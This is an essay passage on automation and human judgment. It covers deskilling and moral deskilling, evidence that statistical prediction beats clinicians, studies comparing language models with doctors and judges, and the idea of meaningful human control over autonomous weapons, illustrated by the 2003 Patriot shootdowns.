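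A company could, for instance, sell the benefits department an "AI score" that contractors abroad produce by skimming each file for thirty seconds. The officer's judgment would have passed to a contractor instead of a machine. He would have less time and information than she did, and the claimants would not know he existed. The description fits current language models less well because they write their own answers, although their developers still pay people to label data and check outputs.

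In a 2015 paper, Sadowski and Pasquale extend the argument beyond the workplace. Their "spectrum of control" runs from monitoring people to manipulating them. They draw on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who thought that modern power relied less on shutting people into factories and prisons than on tracking them continuously. One of their examples is technology that disables a car minutes after its owner misses a loan payment. Without it, a lender's employee would have to decide whether to repossess the car, and the borrower might persuade her to wait a week.

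Sadowski and Pasquale also borrow an imaginary traffic authority from the legal theorist Lawrence Solum. It detects violations by electronic surveillance and uses cranes at the main intersections to lift offenders out of the traffic. They ask what the cranes would do to protesters blocking a road, whom a police officer could decide to leave alone.

Forelle admires Sadowski's book but finds that he generalises broadly across countries and keeps close to Marxist theory without reflecting on its weaknesses. Any theory of this kind also faces the problem that a motive is hard to tell apart from a side effect. Employers may remove judgment because they want control over the work, or because judgment takes time and they don't want to pay for it. The managers of the benefits office could have preferred five minutes a file to twenty because it was cheaper, without caring whether officers argued with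 them.

The remedy depends on the department's motive. A department that only wants to save money might restore the telephone calls if wrongful suspensions became expensive. One that wants compliant officers would probably resist restoring their discretion even if doing so were cheap, and the officers would need a union or a law to get it back.

### Whether work has lost its skill

The evidence is much less favourable to Braverman's claim about the degradation of work in general, though particular occupations did lose skill. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024), in *De-skilling*, discuss the longstanding view that this happened to American craftsmen in the nineteenth century, when mechanised factories replaced artisans' shops. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) cites research by Kunst, who used wage and employment data from more than 160 countries to examine the falling demand for skilled production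 workers.

The sociologist Paul Attewell objected in "The Deskilling Controversy" (1987) that case studies of this sort cannot establish a general decline in skill. A researcher who studies machinists doesn't see the new jobs that appear elsewhere. If half the machinists become machine minders while the number of engineers doubles, the average skill of the workforce can still rise. Kenneth Spenner reviewed the American evidence in the 1980s and found that upgrading and downgrading had roughly balanced.

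Both sides have trouble measuring skill. Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, points out that people often classify very complex work as unskilled because its workers have low status. Organised workers can also force managers to upgrade a job's classification, so a rise in the official skill level might reflect a strong union.

Labour economists later began studying tasks rather than whole jobs. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2003 that computers had replaced people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and had increased demand for work that involves solving problems and dealing with people. This is close to the opposite of what Braverman expected. But their argument assumed that programmers had to write the rules down, which is unnecessary for a system that learns from examples.

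Autor and Neil Thompson revised this account in "Expertise" (2025), arguing that the effect of automating a task depends on whether the task was among the more or less expert parts of the job. Since 1980 computers have taken over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. The accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks, such as adding up columns, and kept the work of finding out why the accounts didn't agree. Their numbers fell and their relative pay rose. The inventory clerks lost more of the expert part of their job, so more people could do what remained, and their numbers grew while their relative pay fell. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across American occupations over four decades. They measured expertise by the vocabulary in descriptions of each job's tasks, reasoning that expert work needs more specialised words.

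Automation can therefore deskill a job, but it can also raise the expertise the job demands. This corrects Braverman but leaves open what happens to judgment, because a job can demand more expertise while allowing less discretion. If a tool handled all the easy benefit claims, the remaining officers would need to know much more law to decide the hard ones. A supervisor could still allow them only five minutes per claim, and neither their wages nor their job descriptions would show this limit.

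Automation can also keep newcomers from acquiring skills in the first place, a problem called never-skilling. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, argue that expertise is turning into the ability to direct AI systems, assess their output and take responsibility for it. In their account, long experience frees experts from explicit rules. A new nurse works through a checklist, while an experienced one sees from a patient's breathing or colour that something is wrong, often before the monitors register it. Automating beginners' simple tasks can therefore raise the expertise a job demands while removing the experience newcomers need to gain it. Rousse and Scapini propose apprenticeships in which novices use AI under a human mentor, but describe their answer as exploratory.

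The change may also be smaller than such accounts suggest. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) think people's work should move towards specifying, checking and overseeing what machines do, but they find this shift barely visible in labour-market data so far.

### Vallor on moral skill

A machinist who loses his craft loses pay and standing. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that technology can deprive people of moral skills as well. She takes Braverman's machinists as her model, and notes that the machines that devalued their knowledge also led other people to develop new skills in engineering and office work.

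Her argument comes from Aristotle, who held that people become just by doing just things, much as builders learn by building. They eventually acquire practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to do it. People cannot learn this from a rulebook, because they also have to find out when the rules don't fit. Learning it takes many real cases, including some that go badly, and usually the example of people who are better at it. If machines decide the cases, people get no practice and never acquire this wisdom.

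Vallor claims that moral skills are a prerequisite for practical wisdom and good character. A person who means well but can't tell when someone is frightened, for example, will often do harm. But moral skill is not quite the same as virtue, since someone can be very good at noticing what other people feel and use that skill to cheat them.

In a 2013 paper on military virtue, Vallor considered weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Soldiers learn restraint partly by having to decide whether to fire. Writers on the ethics of war often discuss the soldier who comes upon an enemy bathing. The enemy is a lawful target, but some soldiers in this position have found that they could not shoot. An army that leaves such decisions to machines may end up with officers who have never made one but will still have to write the machines' orders and judge whether an attack was acceptable.

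Vallor is more hopeful about social robots. Someone who looks after a dying parent may become more patient and better at seeing what another person needs. If a robot kept the parent company all day, the carer would have less work but would lose the chance to learn from it. But exhausted carers can become resentful or rough, and a robot that did the heavy lifting might help them to care well for longer. Vallor therefore writes of moral upskilling as well as deskilling. She doubts that markets and culture are currently pushing technology towards upskilling, and suggests that intervention may be necessary.

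*Against Moral Deference* is even more optimistic about artificial moral agents, advanced systems that would deliberate about what to do. It argues that they could help people develop practical wisdom, given the right arrangements for accountability. Even sophisticated systems would lack the moral perception that responsibility requires, so it seems people would have to notice what matters.

### Practising somewhere else

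People who stop making moral decisions at work still make them at home and among friends, so it isn't obvious that an officer's character would suffer if a machine chose his targets. If moral skill carries over well from one setting to another, he can keep it up by raising children. If it doesn't, being a patient father won't teach him to tell a threatening movement from a frightened one, and he will lose that professional skill when the machine takes over, but he may still be as good a man as before.

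Vallor's argument works only if moral skills are general enough to count as character and specific enough to need practice on the job. This is plausible, since courage under fire and courage in a meeting are different but related. How much a moral skill learned in one setting carries over to another is a factual question that an argument from Aristotle can't settle.

Ferdman (2025) offers a partial reply in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* by separating particular skills, such as basket-weaving or coding, from the core human capacities to know, to create, to form meaningful relationships and to use one's will. Losing a skill can be harmless, since people may use the time to learn another. Losing a capacity is always a cause for worry, she argues, because the capacities are "constitutive of our flourishing", meaning that they are part of what a good life consists of. Similarly, the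 climb is part of what makes reaching the top of Everest worthwhile, and someone who arrives by helicopter gets the view but not the achievement. Deskilling that erodes these capacities would therefore be bad even if the machine did everything perfectly.

Ferdman accepts that a washing machine does no harm, and that someone who lets an AI assistant arrange her day may exercise her capacities in other ways. She worries about the combined effect of delegating many such tasks. An assistant that plans the day, resolves a quarrel with a friend and helps choose a career could leave its user following plans rather than forming them. As automation spreads, people have fewer other opportunities to practise these capacities. The philosopher Charles Ess expects AI systems to take over judging in courts and across civil society too.

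She also thinks that beginners learn from other people that a capacity is worth having. A society that stops valuing critical thinking would have fewer people who could teach it or would bother to learn it. So she calls the problem structural and thinks it's unrealistic to expect individuals to resist it by willpower.

Her case depends on perfectionism, the theory that developing human capacities is good in itself, and someone who thinks a good life is simply a happy one need not accept it. It also focuses on individual abilities. *The Age of De-Skilling* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces a passage in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that human capability exists in networks as well as individuals. Nobody can make a pencil alone, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and others. A society might get by if only some of its members had good judgment. But someone who knows nothing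 about graphite can use a pencil just as well, whereas it is less clear that a doctor can rely on a colleague's compassion in place of their own.

In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) disagrees with Vallor about where moral deskilling is likely to occur. He argues that military virtues depend partly on the roles and institutions in which soldiers act. He concludes that technology is more likely to cause moral deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by preventing individuals from developing the right traits. For example, an army might speed up its strikes until its lawyers had no time to review them. Every lawyer could be as conscientious as before, but the army would be worse at restraint. The benefits officer was in a similar position when she no longer had time to telephone claimants.

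### Saving judgment for harder decisions

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that handing some decisions to a machine can protect a person's judgment. They focus on systems whose users can't see how inputs lead to outputs, and they write mainly about war. They treat judgment as a finite resource that is used up by fatigue, stress and too many decisions and restored by rest, so "a nap is sometimes the operationally sound decision".

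They imagine a commander whose adversary is mobilising forces but has not attacked. She can manage the decisions she faces now. If the enemy opens another front or begins sabotage behind her lines, she will have too many to manage, and she may not notice her first mistakes. Her superiors and subordinates are as busy as she is. She could let an opaque system analyse some of the surveillance data, or launch interceptors when certain triggers occur. She could even let it handle the whole targeting process, but only against incoming missiles and drones. This would free her to use her judgment on other decisions.

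Wood and Rebera argue that a commander should normally avoid opaque systems, and should first try predictable software or delegate to other people. If she does use an opaque system, she needs at least a basic understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make, and she should get to know it as a handler gets to know an animal. They would deny access to anyone who lacks the honesty and self-knowledge to recognise their own limits.

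This fits Vallor's view that technology can support moral skill, and it is a good reply to the claim that all delegation erodes judgment. But the commander has to use her judgment to notice that it is running low, and Wood and Rebera don't think a general rule could do this for her. They also note that a veteran uses less judgment on a decision than a novice does, because experience has made much of it intuitive. A novice who handed over every decision that tired her would have trouble gaining that experience.

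The commander also chooses what to delegate and how to use the attention she saves, but most employees can't. Once the benefits officer agreed with the tool in nine cases out of ten, her managers cut her time for every case instead of giving her more for the one in ten where she disagreed. In *What does “delegation” mean in LLM use*, Mühlhoff (2026) classifies uses of language models by the judgment and the control over knowledge they involve, and warns that without the right conditions delegation "threatens to become moral abdication".

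### The evidence for moral deskilling

There is very little direct evidence that moral deskilling has happened. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on it consists mostly of conceptual papers and narrative reviews, with fewer systematic reviews. The only study with new data that the review describes under this heading was a quasi-experiment in classrooms, which compared groups of students without assigning them at random. It found a modest link between AI and students' development, which is consistent, according to the review, with AI displacing human contact and reflective work. Other explanations could also fit this result, and the study did not cover soldiers or nurses.

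Better evidence would be hard to collect. Researchers could follow new nurses on wards with and without care robots, and test after a few years how well they recognised a patient's distress. But they would have to decide who should judge the answers, and a nurse who does well on a written dilemma may still be unkind to patients. Researchers who study technical skill have an easier task, because a doctor either finds the tumour or misses it. Their results can't replace evidence about moral skill, though, since a doctor who has become worse at reading scans may be no worse at telling a patient what they show.

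## The case for statistical and automated decisions

Psychologists have been counting mistakes such as doctors missing tumours since the middle of the last century, and their results are the main evidence against protecting human judgment. They suggest that the benefits department may suspend fewer blameless claimants by using a formula than by relying on an experienced officer.

### Clinicians and formulas

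Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, compared two ways of predicting behavior in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a prison psychologist has a file on a man due for parole, containing his age, convictions, test results and interview notes. She can use her judgment to predict whether he will reoffend. Or a clerk can make the prediction by giving each fact a fixed weight and adding up the total. Meehl called these the clinical and statistical methods. He found about twenty studies that compared them, and in all but one the statistical method did as well or better.

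By 1996, 136 studies had compared predictions made by formulas with predictions made by people. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reported that formulas were "almost invariably equal to or superior" to people. Four years later, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

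An advantage of 10% is modest. If clinicians were right for 60 patients in 100, the formula would be right for 66. But a formula costs almost nothing to apply, so there is a reason to use it even if it is only as accurate as clinicians.

In a fair comparison, both methods start from the same information, which people usually collect. The research suggests that people are good at collecting information and worse at combining it, so it gives the benefits department no reason to end the officer's telephone calls. Under Meehl's approach, she would keep making them, record what she heard, and let a formula produce the final answer. That would work for common excuses such as illness, but less well for the cancelled bus route, unless someone had thought to put it on the form.

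Formulas outperform experts partly because they are consistent. A psychologist who sees the same file in March and in October may reach different conclusions, perhaps because a man she recommended for parole in the summer has just robbed a shop. A formula's weights stay the same, and they reflect hundreds of past cases rather than the few she remembers best.

The weights in a statistical rule don't need to be precise. *Psychological AI* describes a method for predicting whether defendants will turn up in court. Researchers select a few facts, estimate a weight for each, and round the weights to whole numbers. A judge could work out the resulting score in her head, and rounding can improve predictions because exact weights partly reflect chance patterns in the old data that won't recur.

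### Noise

In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein treat inconsistency as a problem in its own right. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgments that should be the same. In one of their studies, underwriters at an insurance company separately set premiums for the same customers. The company's executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, so a customer's premium depended heavily on which underwriter set it. One might ask for $9,500 and another for $16,700.

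Noise is different from bias, which is an error in a consistent direction. When many people judge one case, their errors combine as follows:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of the answers. Suppose the right premium is $10,000, and the underwriters' answers average $11,000 with a standard deviation of $3,000. In thousands of dollars, their average squared error is 1² + 3², or 10. The figure for a formula that always gave $12,000 would be 2² + 0², or 4. The formula would be more biased than the underwriters but closer to the right answer overall. It would also overcharge every such customer, and none of them could get a better price by asking for a different underwriter.

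Courts are noisy too. Mullainathan, one of the economists behind the bail study described below, points out in a later paper that different judges treat similar defendants differently, and that the same judge's decisions vary from day to day. In an Israeli study, Danziger and colleagues found that parole boards became less likely to release prisoners as a session went on, then more likely again after a meal break. Critics replied that the boards tended to hear prisoners without lawyers at the end of a session, so hunger may explain less of the pattern than it seemed to.

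*Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* uses half a million American asylum decisions by 441 judges to test how well a computer can predict a decision before the judge has heard the case. If the predictions are usually right, the hearing often can't have made much difference, which weakens the argument that we need human judges because they listen. However, a ruling may also be predictable because the law was clear.

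Calling variation "unwanted" assumes that each case has one right answer. That is reasonable for insurance premiums, but two patients with the same heart condition may want different operations. Pasquale feared a "mental monoculture" in which everyone decides alike and nobody notices a shared mistake. Kahneman and his co-authors can reply that most noise isn't useful disagreement. When an officer's bad mood affects a decision, for example, the claimant doesn't benefit and no one learns anything.

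### Predicting who will return to court

Bail is a good test because American judges have to make a prediction and courts keep records of what happened. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider whether a defendant would come back to court, so the researchers trained a program to predict that. They gave it the defendant's current charge, record and age, but not race. The program combined many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it.

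The judges seemed to miss many of the riskiest people. They released almost half of the 1% of defendants the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then failed to appear.

It is harder to show that the program would have done better overall, because researchers see outcomes only for the people judges released. This is called the selective-labels problem. A man jailed until his trial had no chance to miss a hearing, so nobody knows whether he would have. Perhaps he looked safe on paper but told the judge he planned to leave the country. If the program had released him, it might have made a mistake the judge avoided.

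The researchers dealt with part of this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is on duty, so both kinds should see similar defendants. Suppose two judges see 100 defendants each. The lenient one releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict one releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. The researchers have the program choose ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90. Because all 90 were released, the researchers know which of them missed court. If seven of the ten did, so did 11 of the remaining 80. The program would then have jailed as many people as the strict judge, with 11 missed hearings instead of 14.

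This method can test only a program that jails more people than a lenient judge does. To estimate what would happen if the program also released people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to assume that those defendants would have behaved like similar people who had gone free. They checked how much their results depended on this assumption, but it remains the weakest part of the study.

Estimates from simulations suggest that the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime than before. A city that jailed 1,000 people before trial could therefore send as many as 419 of them home. "Crime" here means failing to appear in court, though the abstract reports that violent and other crimes fell too. The simulations did not test how judges act when they see a real score.

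The researchers also trained a program to imitate the judges, and it did better than the judges themselves, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions. The judges apparently had a sensible general approach but did not apply it consistently, because they gave too much weight to whatever stood out about a defendant. Rambachan (2024), also covered in the review, made weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve and still found an improvement when an algorithm replaced them only in the kinds of case where they made systematic mistakes.

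Risk tools used in courts don't always do as well as a program built by leading economists. *Man and machine* describes a 2025 study of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score, in which the tool's recommendations were wrong more often than judges deciding alone. Following them would have meant cash bail for more people who did not go on to reoffend. American courts have used another tool, COMPAS, to assess more than a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, it draws on more than 130 undisclosed variables and predicts no better than untrained workers hired online. To justify buying a particular tool, a court therefore has to compare that tool with its own judges rather than cite Meehl.

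### Language models against doctors and judges

Before Meehl's formulas could be used, someone had to convert information about the patient into numbers. Large language models can process the doctor's notes as written, so they can compete with professionals at more of the job.

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 76 cases from a Boston emergency department. The model and two experienced doctors each suggested diagnoses at several stages of a patient's visit. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model had only the health records that had been available to doctors at the time. Fortune (2026) reports that two other doctors then marked the answers without knowing which were the model's. At triage, when hospital staff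 first assess a patient and know least, the model was right or nearly right in 67.1% of cases. epocrates, a medical reference service, gives the two doctors' figures as 50.0% and 55.3%. These percentages correspond to 51 patients for the model and 38 and 42 for the doctors.

This is good evidence about diagnosis from written records but weaker evidence about emergency medicine, because the two doctors specialised in internal medicine and neither could look at the patient. A doctor at the bedside may notice that a man is sweating or that he lets his wife answer for him, and the model would have this information only if someone had written it down. The researchers called for trials with current patients. OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024 and has since replaced it with much stronger models, so the score probably understates what a model could do with the same files today. Repeating the test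 with a newer model would still not show how well it works on a hospital ward.

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes a harder test. The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly invites an expert to work through a difficult case in print. The researchers built an AI system, CaBot, to write the same kind of discussion, and asked five physicians to rate examples without telling them whether CaBot or an expert had written each one. The physicians usually guessed the author wrongly and tended to rate CaBot's work more highly. But they were rating explanations, and a persuasive explanation can still lead to the wrong diagnosis.

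Comparisons with judges are harder to interpret. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experimenters varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model but sympathy did not, while sympathy swayed the judges.

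Someone who wants judges to apply the law without favouritism might prefer the model. But Posner and Saran, in a passage quoted by the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, think that human judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. They also note that the model decided much as law students had, and that few people think students make better judges than professionals. The experiment involved only 31 judges and one imaginary case, so it can't settle which kind of judge is better. It does show that the researchers needed a view about good judging before they could say whether the model or the judges had done better.

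Models also seem to vary less in their judgments than people do. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) examined how models and people supply terms that a legal text leaves out, and found that people disagreed with one another much more than models did. The models' agreement held across model families, settings and wordings of the question. This is some evidence that litigants would get more uniform treatment from models. But the models may agree because they learned from similar texts, in which case they could make the same mistakes.

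*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. Several models took the Polish qualifying exam for the board that hears disputes over public contracts. On average they got 72% of the facts right, but less than 40% of the legal reasoning. The most advanced, GPT-4.1, wrote rulings that could look professional to non-experts. Another model also marked the answers, and its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4.1 too, so the failure is weak evidence about present models. The difficulty with marking is more likely to last, because people may need an expert to judge whether a new model has passed.

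### Neutral administration and algorithm aversion

Cary Coglianese, who teaches administrative law at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks responsible automation would also serve the old ideal that government should carry out the law faithfully. Legislatures rely on thousands of officials to carry out the laws they pass, and some of those officials are lazy, biased or corrupt. Much of administrative law exists to control their discretion. Software doesn't favour relatives, and it treats every file according to the aims its designers set. The designers also have to state those aims precisely, which could push legislators to be clearer about what they want.

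Coglianese doesn't think agencies need to explain every step inside a complex program. When an inspector fines a food company for storing meat at too high a temperature, she has to show that her thermometer is accurate, but nobody expects her to explain how it works. He thinks an agency could similarly justify a program by explaining its purpose and showing that it had passed proper tests. His examples include the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses a program to identify patients at high risk of suicide because psychiatrists were bad at it.

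The comparison with a thermometer works for suicide risk, because the agency can find out whether the predictions were right, but it works badly for the benefits rule, because no instrument can measure a "good reason" for missing an appointment. Coglianese also accepts that an automated government could lack empathy, and that agencies should give people a chance to speak to a human being and feel understood.

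Many people would resist even an accurate program. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, define algorithm aversion as a preference for human forecasters or decision-makers over algorithms. To them, this preference seems a serious mistake when the algorithm performs better at an agreed task, such as detecting cancer, but sensible when people perform better. When nobody knows which is better, it may or may not be a mistake.

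They trace the aversion to several causes. People want to make their own decisions, have moral qualms about being judged by a machine, and believe that some experts know things no algorithm could. They often don't understand why algorithms do well, and they forgive a person's error more readily than a machine's. After one notorious failure, for example, a hospital might abandon a program that missed 5 tumours in 100 and go back to doctors who missed 8.

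Only some of these causes are errors. A hospital can publish figures to correct a false belief about how many tumours its doctors miss. But a patient who wants to choose her own treatment has made no mistake about the odds, so the figures give her no reason to change her mind. Sunstein and Gaffe allow for this when they write that algorithms may have benefits and drawbacks beyond accuracy. "Aversion" is a slightly unfair word for such a preference because it makes a value sound like an irrational fear.

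### Objections to the comparisons

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi object to what they call the "Awful Human Argument", which moves from the fact that people decide badly to the conclusion that machines would decide better. They think machines decide differently rather than better or worse, because machines favour whatever is easy to put into numbers. But the bail study didn't rest on human failings alone, since it measured people and machines on the same cases. That comparison was possible only because there was an outcome to count, and critics have several reasons to doubt what such outcomes show.

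A program may predict the wrong thing. *Judging facts, judging norms* compares asking people whether a fact is present with asking them whether someone has broken a rule. People may say that a dog in a photograph looks aggressive but hesitate to say that it breaks a building's ban on aggressive dogs. A program that learned from the first answers would enforce the ban more harshly than those people would. The benefits tool might similarly learn which claimants failed to send in an excuse, which is easy to record, when the rule depends on whether they had one. Defenders can reply that a program's target is at least written down, so people can find it and argue about it, whereas an officer may not know what she is responding to.

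Judges also have more than one aim. They may care more about violence than about missed hearings, and they may want to avoid jailing black defendants at a higher rate. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a program could reduce crime and racial disparities at the same time, but they could only account for aims they could measure. A judge might also release a woman because she is the only person who can look after her children, accepting some extra risk that she will miss her hearing. If she missed it, the records would show that but not the children, so the researchers would count a reasonable decision as a mistake. A court could add children to the formula, but someone would have to decide how to weigh a child's care against missed hearings.

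The records may be unfair. If police search young men in one district much more often than in another, they will make more arrests there even if people in both districts commit the same crimes, and a program trained on those arrests will treat the first district as more dangerous. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* therefore used convictions instead of arrests, because a conviction requires much stronger evidence. This removes many wrongful arrests, but it also leaves out crimes that never reached a verdict, and it can't add the crimes that police missed in the district they searched less. The bail study's main outcome, failure to appear, is less open to this objection because the court itself records it. Judges also read these police records, and researchers can't rerun a judge's decision with the defendant's address changed, as they can with a program.

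Finally, a good average may hide terrible decisions in unusual cases. Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema every week. A formula predicts that he will go tonight, but he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. Meehl thought that such exceptions were real, but that clinicians saw them too often and lost more than they gained by departing from the formula. That is a good reply if all mistakes are equally bad, but it is less convincing when the formula's mistakes repeatedly affect the same people, such as claimants who live on a rural bus route, while an officer's would have been scattered more or less at random.

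### Whether the advantage would last

Despite these objections, the evidence favours a well-tested program over an unaided expert where people agree on the outcome and can check it. Recent models have extended this advantage to work that once seemed too messy for statistics. But almost all of these studies compared machines with people who still had their skills, so they provide little evidence about whether judgment erodes once decisions are automated.

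The machines' better results depended partly on people. Doctors and nurses, for example, wrote the records that o1-preview read. Pasquale's warning about software that replaces the experts it learns from applies here. If doctors examined patients less well, the next model would have less information to work with.

The bail study has a similar problem. The researchers could test their program because judges disagreed about whom to release. If every court followed the same score, strict and lenient judges would release the same people, and researchers could no longer compare the judges. People with high scores would all go to jail, so nobody would learn whether some of them had become safe to release. A court could keep learning by releasing a few of them at random, but it would be hard to defend that policy to anyone they went on to harm.

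The machine's advantage could still last. Some outcomes, such as death or a missed hearing, are easy to record without an expert, and a model could learn from sensors and laboratory tests instead of a doctor's notes. A department might also keep a small group of skilled people to check the system. But to answer the erosion argument, supporters of automation would have to follow hospitals or courts for years after people there had stopped deciding unaided, and show that decisions were still better after diseases, laws and bus routes had changed.

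## Meaningful human control in war and in law

A department that trusts its formula but doesn't want to lose officers who can judge a case may use the formula and require an officer to stay in control of each decision. Many governments favour this compromise, and most disputes about it concern what counts as control. A signature is weak evidence of control, since the benefits officer kept signing suspensions after she no longer had time to check them. Supporters of the compromise therefore ask for meaningful human control, the standard that people must have real influence over and responsibility for what an automated system does.

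### A campaigners' phrase

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Once someone activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A remotely operated drone is different if a person still chooses each target.

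In 2013 the British government assured Parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, replied in April that the government needed to explain what kind of control it meant. The group called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the word "meaningful" in a 2016 paper for the group. They expected most people to accept that a machine should not use force without any human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, does not really have control. They concluded from these two claims that the technology must be predictable, and that its users must have accurate information, have time to intervene and be accountable for the result. Their list is close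 to the conditions for judgment but leaves out practice.

Diplomats soon took up the idea. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members held expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a group of governmental experts to build on that work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The phrase "meaningful human control" suited these meetings because governments could support it without agreeing on what it meant or which weapons to ban.

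### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define the term in "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their actions when those actions come from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. They turned this into two conditions for controlling a machine.

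The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. The benefits department wants to penalise claimants who had no good reason for missing appointments. If the council cancels a bus route and the recommendations for claimants on that route do not change, the system is not tracking the department's reasons. The system includes people and procedures as well as software, so an officer with time to telephone claimants could make the system as a whole track reasons that the software misses.

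Tracking does not require anyone to approve each action. A well-designed system could respond to human reasons with nobody watching it, and a person who triggers the system might have no influence on whether it responds to those reasons.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person, among those who designed or used the system, can understand what it is capable of and also understands that others may rightly blame her for what it does. People can similarly trace a drunk driver's crash to his earlier decision to drink, even if he was unable to steer properly when he crashed. The manager who chose the cutoff of 70 could satisfy the condition if she knew roughly how many blameless claimants it would suspend and accepted that she was answerable for them. It would not be enough if only the software company understood the tool and the manager just took the blame.

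This definition is better than a rule about signatures, but it leaves open whose reasons count. A designer may want few wrongful suspensions, while a manager wants to save money and an officer wants to be kind. A system that responds to one of these reasons may ignore the others. The definition also protects less human judgment than it seems to, because an office could meet the tracing condition with one well-informed manager even if none of its officers could still decide a case unaided.

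### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects, its software classifies them, and the system can fire automatically or leave firing to the crew. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading towards them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired.

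The inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq justified. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not easily compare what they saw with what other units saw. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

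The F/A-18 was lost on 2 April. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes how a Patriot unit tracked what looked like a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not give an order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

People were formally in charge both times, but neither case satisfies the tracking condition. The commanders' reasons included protecting their own pilots as well as their own troops, but the radar, software and crew together responded to how an object was moving, not to the fact that it was a friendly aircraft. They should also have responded to the wider situation. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force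 thought that largely automatic operation made sense against heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to these conditions.

Tracing is harder to assess. The engineers understood the classification criteria but did not know how the army would deploy each battery. The crew could expect blame if they shot down a friendly aircraft, but did not know how easily the software might misclassify one as a missile. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, later wrote that tests before the war had shown this risk. If so, some officials may have known enough to satisfy the condition. That would have helped an inquiry assign responsibility without protecting the pilots.

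These cases also suggest that supervising a machine can require more skill than operating one. Hawley argued in "Patriot Wars" (2017) that the army had relied on routine drills, but that crews needed enough expertise to recognise when the software had misread an unusual situation. Even an expert crew could have been wrong about the Tornado. If the object had been a missile, they might have died waiting for more information.

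### Target reviews in Gaza

The Patriot crew had a minute to decide because something was flying towards them. Press accounts from Gaza describe even shorter reviews of people who were not attacking anyone at that moment.

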